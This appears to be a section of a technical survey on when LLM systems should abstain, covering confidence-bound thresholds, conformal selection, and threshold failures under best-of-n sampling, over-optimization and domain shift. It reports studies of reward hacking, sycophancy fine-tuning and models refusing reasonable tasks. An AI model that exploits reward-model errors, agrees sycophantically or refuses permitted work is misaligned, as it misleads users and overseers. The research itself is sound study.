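Fitted probabilities are estimates, and an operator may want something firmer, such as 95% confidence that at most 10% of the answers shown are bad. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that works with any score, calibrated or not. Applied to a reward score, it has five steps:

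1. Run the complete system on held-out questions and have people label each answer good or bad.
2. Choose a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the labels.
3. For each threshold, count the answers that reach it (n) and the bad ones among them (k).
4. From n and k, compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
5. Keep the threshold with the widest coverage whose bound meets the target. If none does, report that the target is out of reach.

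The bound is necessary because the observed error rate k/n may be low by luck. In the GopherCite test on Natural Questions, about 72 of the 80 attempted answers were good at 70% coverage, for an observed error rate of 10%. If the true rate were 15%, a result this good would still not be unusual. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate that remains plausible. It is the value u at which the chance of seeing k errors or fewer has dropped to δ, the accepted risk that the bound is wrong:

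sum from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × uʲ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. With 8 errors in 80 answers and δ at 5%, u is about 17%, so an operator could promise users an error rate below 20% but not below 10%. A simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate and gives 24%.

When there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = δ. For a target of 10%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, or 28.4, so the operator needs 29 answers with no errors. A target of 5% requires 59 such answers, and a target of 1% requires 299. To certify 10% when some answers are bad, the operator needs 46 answers if one is bad, 61 if two are, and 103 if five are. These counts include only answers above the threshold, so a system that attempts half of all questions needs twice that many labeled questions. Even if all 115 of GopherCite's answers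 had been good, the test could not have certified an error rate below 2.6%.

### Accounting for several tries

If an operator tries many thresholds, one of them may pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. For example, with four candidates and δ = 5%, each bound has at most a 1.25% chance of being wrong, so all four hold together with at least 95% confidence.

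| Threshold | Coverage | Errors / attempted | Observed error | Bound, δ = 5% | Bound, δ = 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 33% | 2 / 100 | 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 6 / 160 | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 14 / 220 | 6.4% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 28 / 280 | 10.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% |

An operator who looked only at the observed error would set the threshold at 0.5 and answer 93% of questions. Using the uncorrected bound would raise the threshold to 1.0, and using the corrected bound would raise it to 1.5, which covers 53%. More labels would reduce this large loss of coverage, because the bounds move closer to the observed rates as the counts grow.

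*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives an alternative to dividing δ. The operator chooses a threshold on one part of the labeled data and computes the bound on the other. Because only one threshold is tested, the bound can use the full δ, but it is computed from fewer answers. With half of the 300 answers set aside, the threshold of 1.0 would have about 7 errors in 110 attempts and a bound of 12%, so it would fail. The threshold of 1.5 would have about 3 errors in 80 attempts and a bound of 9%, so it would pass.

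Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to reduce the number of tries. Their algorithm sorts the labeled examples by score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With 5,000 examples, it needs 13 tries, and each gets δ/13.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) goes through the answers from the highest score to the lowest, keeping a running total. For a target error rate of 10%, each good answer adds 0.1 and each bad one subtracts 0.9, so nine good answers offset one bad one. The method picks the lowest threshold for which the total exceeds zero by a safety margin at that threshold and every higher one. It needs to test only the scores that occur in the data, because the error rate cannot change between them.

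### How the guarantees held up

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with δ at 0.1%. The classifier mislabeled about 6.5% of the images when it had to label every one. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier labeled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong; with a target of 5%, it labeled 96% and got 4.9% wrong. The method gave up little coverage, but few developers of question-answering systems have 5,000 labeled answers for setting a threshold.

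Dong and Shinnou tested their method on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Instead of a reward score, they used semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. They randomly split the data in half 100 times, each time setting a threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. *COIN* (2025) had already used the same basic rule of choosing the widest coverage whose upper bound on error meets the target.

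The table shows the averages for two of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Without abstention, Qwen2.5-14B answered 16.8% of questions incorrectly and Vicuna-13B answered 34.7% incorrectly.

| Target | Qwen2.5-14B: error | Qwen2.5-14B: coverage | Vicuna-13B: error | Vicuna-13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% | 66% | 5.5% | 4% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 87% | 7.1% | 13% |
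| 15% | 14.1% | 96% | 13.5% | 47% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 100% | 18.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 16.8% | 100% | 23.7% | 79% |

The average error is below the target in every case except Vicuna-13B at 5%. In that case, the method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the figures describe only those 14. This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts every split without a threshold as a success. But a threshold is less trustworthy if most other samples of the same size would have produced none.

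The choice of bound made a large difference at strict targets. On TriviaQA with a target of 5%, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The Clopper–Pearson bound gave one in every split for four of them.

The experiments also depart from the theorem, whose proof requires a fixed list of K thresholds and uses δ/K for each. Dong and Shinnou instead tried every observed score as a threshold, using the full δ each time. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, in which a researcher tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. Their published algorithm does not stop at a failure, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover these results, even though the error rates mostly stayed within the targets.

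### Selecting answers from a batch

Conformal methods compare a new answer directly with labeled ones. They assume that the new questions and the labeled ones are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same source in no particular order. In the version by Gui and colleagues, each new answer gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of bad labeled answers that score at least as high) / (number of labeled answers + 1)

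With 99 labeled answers, if two bad ones score at least as high as the new answer, its p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. A low p-value means that bad answers rarely score this well.

The system then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select from a batch of new answers. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and gives each one a limit, which is its rank times the target, divided by the batch size. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, shows the answers up to and including that one, and declines the rest. Suppose five answers have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40, and the target is 10%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the system shows the first three answers and declines the other two.

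With this procedure, the share of selected answers that are bad is at most the target on average over many repetitions with new data, but it can be higher in a particular batch. The confidence-bound methods offer a stronger guarantee because they give high confidence that the error rate at the chosen threshold is below the target.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with two language models that were already old in 2024. With a target of 5%, it selected about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from OPT-13B, whose answers were bad about half the time. A few hundred labeled examples were enough for good results, both on TriviaQA and in a second test on machine-written chest X-ray reports. However, Gui and colleagues judged the TriviaQA answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer, which is cheaper but less reliable than human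 rating.

The guarantee is much weaker for a system that answers one user at a time, because each batch then contains only one question. The share of bad answers in that batch is 1 if the system gives a bad answer, and 0 if it gives a good answer or declines. The method therefore limits bad answers to 10% of all questions asked, not 10% of questions answered. A system that answered 20 of 100 questions and got 10 wrong would meet that target, although half of the answers its users saw were bad.

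## How the threshold fails under repeated sampling, optimisation and new questions

Every method for setting a threshold assumes that new answers will resemble the ones people have labeled. An operator can break this assumption by sampling more candidates or by training the language model to score higher, and users can break it by asking about something new. The share of bad answers that score above the fixed threshold then changes.

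### More candidates and more false passes

Suppose the language model can't answer a question, so every candidate it writes is bad, and each candidate has a 1% chance of a misleadingly high reward score. With one candidate, the system shows a bad answer 1% of the time. With N candidates, it declines only if all of them score below the threshold. If the errors are independent,

chance of showing a bad answer = 1 − 0.99^N

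If each bad candidate has an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 4% for four bad candidates, 15% for 16 and 47% for 64. To keep that chance at 1% with 64 candidates, the operator would need a threshold that a single bad candidate passes only 0.016% of the time. If the scores of bad candidates follow a normal distribution, that threshold is about 1.3 standard deviations higher than the original.

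The next table adds an equal number of easy questions to the hard ones described above. Every candidate answer to an easy question is good and has a 60% chance of passing.

| Candidates per question | Good answers shown, per 100 questions | Bad answers shown, per 100 questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 4 | 49 | 2 | 4% |
| 16 | 50 | 7 | 13% |
| 64 | 50 | 24 | 32% |

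Going from one candidate to four is worthwhile because it adds 19 good answers and only one or two bad ones. Beyond four, almost every easy question already has a passing answer, so extra candidates add only bad answers.

The extra candidates make the threshold less reliable in the example because the candidates for each question are either all good or all bad. If each candidate were good or bad independently of the others, an answer with a score of 1.5 would be equally likely to be good whether it was the best of 64 or the only candidate. Real questions are probably somewhere in between, since some are hard enough that nearly every attempt fails.

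When all the candidates for a question are equally good, the scores of the rejected ones are informative too. In the example, about 38 of 64 candidates pass on an easy question, but on average fewer than one passes on a hard question. A system that answered only if at least three candidates passed would give bad answers to 3% of the hard questions instead of 47%, and would withhold almost no good answers.

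That calculation assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic. If all 64 candidates were identical, they would have the same score, and the chance of a false pass would stay at 1%. GopherCite draws its candidates from up to ten web pages, so several may repeat the same claim and quotation. If candidates from the same page always passed or failed together, but the pages were independent of each other, ten pages would give a 9.6% chance of at least one false pass. Whatever the correlation, that chance can't exceed 64%, the sum of 64 chances of 1%.

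Correlation between the reward model's errors can lower the average rate at which bad answers pass, yet leave users who ask about certain subjects much worse off. Suppose the reward model overrates bad answers on only one subject, which accounts for a tenth of the hard questions, and each bad candidate on that subject has a 10% chance of passing. Averaged over all hard questions, a single candidate still passes 1% of the time. The best of 64 passes on about 10% of hard questions, including nearly all of those on that subject. Requiring three passing candidates would barely help, because about six of the 64 usually pass on that subject.

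An operator should therefore set the threshold using answers that the system selected as it will in use, with the same language model and number of candidates. Menick and colleagues measured their curves this way. An operator who later changed the number of candidates would need to measure again.

The number of candidates can also grow without anyone changing the setting. A system that keeps sampling until one candidate passes, up to a limit of 64, has the same 47% chance of showing a bad answer as one that always samples 64. If a user gets "I don't know" and asks again, the system draws another 64 candidates, which raises the chance across both attempts to 72%.

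### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning makes the language model write high-scoring answers more often, including answers that the reward model overrates. If the operator then uses the same reward model to decide which answers to show, it will probably overrate the same answers again. The operator may mistake this for progress, because scores go up and the system says "I don't know" less often.

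Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the score can diverge from real quality. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

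As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is over-optimization. Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original language model. For best-of-n reranking, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for 16 candidates and 1.8 for 64. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off.

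The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α / 2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, but 64 candidates already give 92% of the largest possible gain. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

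The effect on a threshold depends on why the proxy is wrong. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so a higher threshold still improves the answers shown. The operator only needs to correct the calibration.

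Noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learned to reward length. A language model trained on that score may then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The longest and worst of those answers could have the highest scores, so raising the threshold would remove the better ones first.

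The experiments didn't test abstention, and the falling curve doesn't show that a threshold would fail. The curve shows average quality at different stages of optimization, whereas a threshold depends on how the reward score ranks answers from a single system. The score could still rank a trained model's answers well even if they were worse on average. The experiments also leave out cases where human raters themselves prefer a bad answer. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 series, which were not capable of manipulating a reward model, and they say their formulas may break down for models that are.

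### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their theoretical model, if a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of up to K, the average improvement in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of them relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and may exploit the reward model's errors instead. The logarithm grows very slowly, so if p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

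To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They reranked up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between data sizes, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is much better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the preference labels.

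No people rated these answers. The researchers also approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed sample, rather than training a language model. Actual training can produce answers that the original model would almost never write, so the test may have missed some of the worst failures. Still, the results suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a few thousand more comparisons of the same kind to make a heavily optimized score trustworthy.

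### Abstention after reinforcement learning

GopherCite provides some direct evidence that a threshold can still work after reinforcement learning. For ELI5, the same reward model supplied the training reward, and its scores determined which of 16 candidates was selected and whether that answer was shown. Even so, the answers that passed the threshold were clearly better than the full set.

But the training was fairly light. Menick and colleagues ran it for 520 steps, kept 60% of the generator's layers fixed and penalized drift from the starting model. They also measured the threshold's effect on the trained system's own answers. The result doesn't show that a threshold chosen before the training would have worked afterward, or that any threshold would still work after much heavier training.

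On ELI5, as GopherCite ranked more candidates from the generator trained with reinforcement learning, raters found fewer of the selected answers plausible, possibly because the reward model favored claims that stayed very close to their quotations. Such claims, like GopherCite's statement that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, are easy to support but may not answer the question. If the reward model overrates these answers, many of them will pass a threshold on its score.

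Reinforcement learning also made the generator's answers more alike. With 64 similar candidates, there are fewer independent chances of a false pass than with 64 varied ones. But if the reward model overrates one of the similar candidates, it probably overrates most of the others too, so agreement among their scores is weaker evidence that the answer is good.

### Calibration after sycophancy training

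Training on a flawed reward might also make the language model's own confidence less reliable, and some systems use that confidence instead of a reward score. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The training reward gave the model 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and deducted 1 point for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2 points, and confident wording earned up to 0.5 more.

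Sahoo compared the resulting model with the original model and with a version trained on 3,000 correct answers to TriviaQA questions. All three answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Each model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. For the second measurement, Sahoo fitted a correction to these probabilities on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800.

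| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE), all 1,000 questions | Calibration error (ECE) after correction, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 54.9% | 10.3% | 4.2% |

Sycophancy training raised the calibration error by only 0.6 percentage points compared with the original model. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. After the correction, the sycophantic model was better calibrated than the original. Sahoo points out that it was still worse calibrated than the model trained on correct answers, but a gap of half a percentage point on 800 questions is weak evidence of lasting damage.

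The experiment therefore doesn't show the collapse named in the paper's title. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect either, because the confidence interval for each model's error is about five percentage points wide. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that longer training would probably have a larger effect. The study measured the answering model's probabilities, so it provides only indirect evidence about reward scores.

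### New kinds of question

A threshold can also fail when nobody has changed the system. In the made-up example below, it works well on the labeled questions, but users then start asking either harder questions or questions about an unfamiliar subject, where the reward model is worse at spotting bad answers.

| Questions | Share of all answers that are good | Good answers that pass | Bad answers that pass | Coverage | Selective risk |
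|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled set | 80% | 90% | 20% | 76% | 5% |
| Harder questions | 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84% | 14% |

With the harder questions, the reward model separates good answers from bad ones as well as before, but the risk is five times as high because there are more bad answers. Coverage falls from 76% to 48%, so an operator who watches how often the system declines would notice a change. With the unfamiliar subject, the risk almost triples while coverage rises. The system would seem more confident to the operator, who would need new labels to discover the problem.

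Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this problem in an earlier generation of question-answering models. They trained a model on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its probabilities were unreliable for deciding when it should decline.

Kamath and colleagues trained a separate calibrator to predict when the model would be wrong. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered, compared with 48% using the model's own probabilities. The calibrator did better when its training included the model's behavior on unfamiliar questions, even if those came from a different source than the test questions. An operator may therefore benefit from labeling several kinds of unusual question, even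 without knowing exactly what users will ask.

The calibrator wasn't a reward model, and evidence about reward models is thinner. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results show that coverage, at least, can change a great deal when a threshold is carried over from one dataset to another. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, provides some evidence about calibration. It selected settings with an expected calibration error of at most 5% on held-out data from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference comparisons. On RewardBench, a benchmark from a different source, the error was usually below 10%.

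The two figures suggest that moving to a new dataset doesn't necessarily destroy calibration, but they are upper limits and don't show how much the error changed. They also cover only comparisons between two answers. A reward model could compare answers equally well on a new subject and still score all of them too high for a global threshold to work.

### A separate judge

One remedy is to use a second reward model to decide whether to show the selected answer. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 64 bad candidates passes the first reward model 47% of the time. If the second model wrongly passes 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent of the first model's, the selected answer passes both only 0.5% of the time. The second model scores only the selected answer, so its chance of error doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

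The benefit of a second model shrinks quickly if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it passes half of the bad answers that fooled the first model, the system still shows a bad answer to 24% of the hard questions. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic results might not transfer to people. A judge should therefore have different training data, preferably a different starting model, and no part in reranking or reinforcement learning.

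GopherCite's second reward model shared most of its training data with the first, so it is a poor test of how a more independent judge would perform. An operator can estimate how much two models' errors overlap by collecting bad answers that the first model selected and scored above the threshold, then measuring the share that the second model also passes. The second model's accuracy on ordinary pairs could be a poor guide to that share.

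### Penalizing disagreement

Another remedy is to estimate how uncertain each reward score is and lower the score accordingly:

cautious score = r − β × u

Here r is the average score from several reward models, u measures their disagreement, and β sets the size of the penalty (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas). If two answers both average 1.2 but have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.9, then with β at 1 their cautious scores are 1.1 and 0.3, and only the first passes a threshold of 1.0. The penalty could help against repeated sampling, which tends to select answers that one reward model has overrated by chance.

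*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty:

- 20 small networks that all use the same language model's internal representation of the answer
- eight versions of the reward model, each with its own small set of additional trained weights
- 20 passes through one model, with a different random part of its final representation switched off each time
- a Bayesian method that estimates the uncertainty in the weights of the last layer.

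In the comparison, a reward model counts as confident about a pair of answers if their ranges, r ± β × u, don't overlap. A combined measure goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian method scored highest in most settings, but it did worse than the 20 small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian method and the small networks did much better when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs to score answers than when they started from a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the developers attribute to overconfidence.

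*RewardUQ* did not test reranking, reinforcement learning or abstention, so it can't show whether a cautious score makes a better threshold. In earlier work on smaller reward models, Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between disagreement and error. *RewardUQ* also cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors).

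Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested models that overrated jargon after training on the same data. An ensemble of such models might give a jargon-filled answer similar scores that are all too high.

There is also a technical difficulty that matters especially for a global threshold. Because the pairwise loss doesn't fix the level of the scores for each question, two reward models that score the same pair of answers 2 and 1, and 5 and 4, seem to disagree although they predict the same preference. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty when training its ensembles:

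(score of preferred answer + score of rejected answer)²

The penalty pushes the two scores for each question toward an average of zero. This makes the ensemble's disagreement more meaningful, but it could also remove the differences between questions that a global threshold relies on. *RewardUQ* gives the penalty a small weight, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on abstention. An operator should therefore check how well the cautious score works for comparing answers to different questions.

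### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new ratings of the answers that the current system gives, and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this would help if developers divided reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trained a new reward model before each one. According to their formula, the final gold score would rise by

β × d × log k

With α at 1, β at 0.2 and d at 5, the gain from reinforcement learning would be 3.4 with a single reward model and 4.8 with four stages. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Retraining would reduce the harm from answers unlike the training data, but the formula leaves α unchanged, so the loss from ordinary noise in the scores would remain.

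Choosing a new threshold takes far fewer labels than retraining. Suppose an operator believes that 10% of the answers shown are bad, and raters check 100 recent ones chosen at random. If the true rate has risen to 20%, they should find about 20 bad answers. If the rate were still 10%, they would find 20 or more in only about one in 500 such checks, so 100 labels are usually enough to detect a change this large.

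Raters should also check a random sample of the answers that the system withheld. Ratings of the displayed answers can show that the threshold is too low, but not that it is too high. If users start asking about a subject where the reward model underrates good answers, the system may decline hundreds of questions it could have answered well, even though every answer it displays is excellent.

A single random sample can miss a problem in a small group of questions. If 5% of the displayed answers concern medicine, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them. Even if the error rate on medical questions rose from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate would rise by only two percentage points. An operator therefore has to take separate samples for any subject that is a particular concern and any subject that users have only recently started asking about.

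## Whether raters and reward models penalise honest refusals

GopherCite's generator always attempts an answer, so its raters never judged an "I don't know", and their ratings provide little evidence of what people think of refusals. A developer who wants the language model itself to say "I don't know" needs raters or a reward model to score that reply, and if wrong answers score higher, training will teach the model to guess.

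A refusal can get a low score for reasons other than its honesty. Suppose a model is asked how many people watched the 1932 opening ceremony at Lake Placid, and the correct answer is about 4,000. A rater who prefers "About 4,000 people" to "I don't know" is choosing the more useful reply. A rater who prefers "More than 10,000 people" to "I don't know", knowing that the number is wrong, is penalising honesty. Other raters may prefer the wrong number because they believe it, and their ratings have the same effect on training even if they have nothing against refusals. Clearer instructions could change the choices of raters who dislike refusals, but raters who believed the wrong answer need a better way to check it.

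Few studies have tested abstentions directly. Most concern hedged answers or safety refusals, and people may react differently to those.

### Abstentions compared with wrong answers

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each judge 18 replies to questions from TruthfulQA. For every question, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct answer, which the researchers checked, and a false one. Some participants used a system that never refused, and others used one that refused either rarely or often, with or without a reason such as conflicting information. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or something very similar.

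On average, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they must have noticed some of the errors.

The averages don't show whether people preferred an answer they had recognized as wrong. Suppose that people give 6 points to any answer they believe, 3 to a refusal and 2 to an error they spot. If they spot 40% of the false answers, those answers average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points. False answers would then outscore refusals, even though everyone prefers a refusal to an error they spot. To find out whether people prefer errors they recognize to refusals, researchers would need to compare refusals with only those false answers that the participant had marked as inaccurate.

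The setting may also have made refusals look worse than they would in practice. Every question had a known answer, so a refusal was never the best possible reply. Participants also judged prepared replies without having to act on them. Someone who relies on a false answer about a medicine or a tax deadline may later wish the system had declined.

Giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals if the system refused rarely, but not if it refused often. Even when it gave reasons, the system that refused rarely satisfied people slightly less on average than the one that never refused. Refusing also did not increase trust in the system, because participants did not rate its remaining answers as more accurate. This is discouraging because the answers of a system like GopherCite do become more accurate when it withholds the doubtful ones. People with a strong need for definite answers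 rated refusing systems lower and were worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two language models, provide a much larger sample but a less exact comparison. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 of these user comparisons. He trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled replies to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model lacks an ability or information.

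| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reply | 36% | no figure |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Technical refusals are the closest to abstentions, although they include replies such as "I cannot access real-time data", which describe missing tools rather than missing knowledge. They won far less often than normal replies, but the votes don't record whether the competing reply was correct. If most of the competing replies were correct, users should have preferred them, and the low win rate would not show that users penalise honesty. The models that refused may also have been weaker in other ways, or may have faced harder prompts.

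### Safety refusals

Users have a different complaint when a system refuses their request as harmful. They may feel judged, or suspect that the system could have helped. The lower win rate of ethical refusals on Chatbot Arena is consistent with this explanation, which is a reason not to use the 8% or 4% figure as an estimate for "I don't know".

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users stop writing after a refusal. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a risky request from one user and fulfill a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev used logs from 15 models to compare what users did next. Some models appeared in two collections of logs, and 13 combinations of model and collection had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points.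 The other six showed no clear effect.

The method gives better evidence of cause and effect than the Chatbot Arena votes, which Kireyev notes come without causal adjustment. But it would be a poor measure of how people value abstentions, because a user who reads "I don't know" may leave to consult a better source, as the designers would hope, while some people keep writing because they are annoyed. The one sizable positive estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who repeated the refused request.

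*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of safety refusals, found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The study didn't test abstentions, but users might similarly react less negatively to an abstention if the system shares what it did find, such as the date of a ceremony when it can't find the size of the crowd.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Replacing human raters with AI judges might therefore make a reward model more lenient toward ethical refusals but not toward "I don't know".

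### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what raters penalize when they give an answer a single quality score. The researchers collected 900 texts, most of them written by four language models, including summaries of news articles, product descriptions and replies to "how to" questions. One group of people marked each text for ten types of error, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, by much more than factual errors did.

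This result concerns a model refusing a task it could have done. Refusing to summarize an article that is in the prompt is hard to excuse, whereas a model may have good reason not to guess the size of a crowd in 1932. The estimate also depends on few examples, since refusals occurred in about 2% of the texts, or roughly 17 of the 900.

Factual errors may have lowered the ratings less because raters didn't notice them. Anyone can recognize a refusal, but spotting a false statement takes knowledge or research. When several people marked the same texts, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

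In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in a cautious or an assertive tone. They themselves carefully marked the errors in 300 of the texts and compared their marks with the crowdworkers'. The last column below is a rough estimate of the share of errors that crowdworkers missed, calculated from the two error rates.

| Tone | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Share missed |
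|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in normal and assertive texts, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. If some of the errors they marked weren't real, they missed even more than the table suggests. But the researchers checked no more than about 60 texts in each tone, so the percentages are uncertain. A false statement in a long product description may also be easier to overlook than a wrong date in a one-line answer. The estimates suggest only that the share of missed errors can be large and that it grows with the confidence of the writing.

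### Words of doubt in human preferences

A hedged answer such as "I'm not certain, but I think about 4,000 people watched" still gives the user an estimate, so evidence about how raters treat hedging applies only partly to "I don't know". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four sets of preference data for words of doubt and found them in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose texts with words of doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty.

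These differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues did not adjust them for whether the answers were correct. Doubtful answers may simply be worse on average. In another part of the study, nine language models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, and many of the prompts asked them to express their confidence. They were right 53% of the time when they used words of certainty and 32% when they used words of doubt. Guessing would give 25%. A rater who can't check an answer therefore has some reason to mark it down for sounding doubtful.

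The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested had a much stronger preference than the annotators, though the annotators were comparing texts that also differed in many other ways. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained the model on the same four datasets. For questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain replies and expressions of doubt means that more than 99% of raters should prefer the plain reply.

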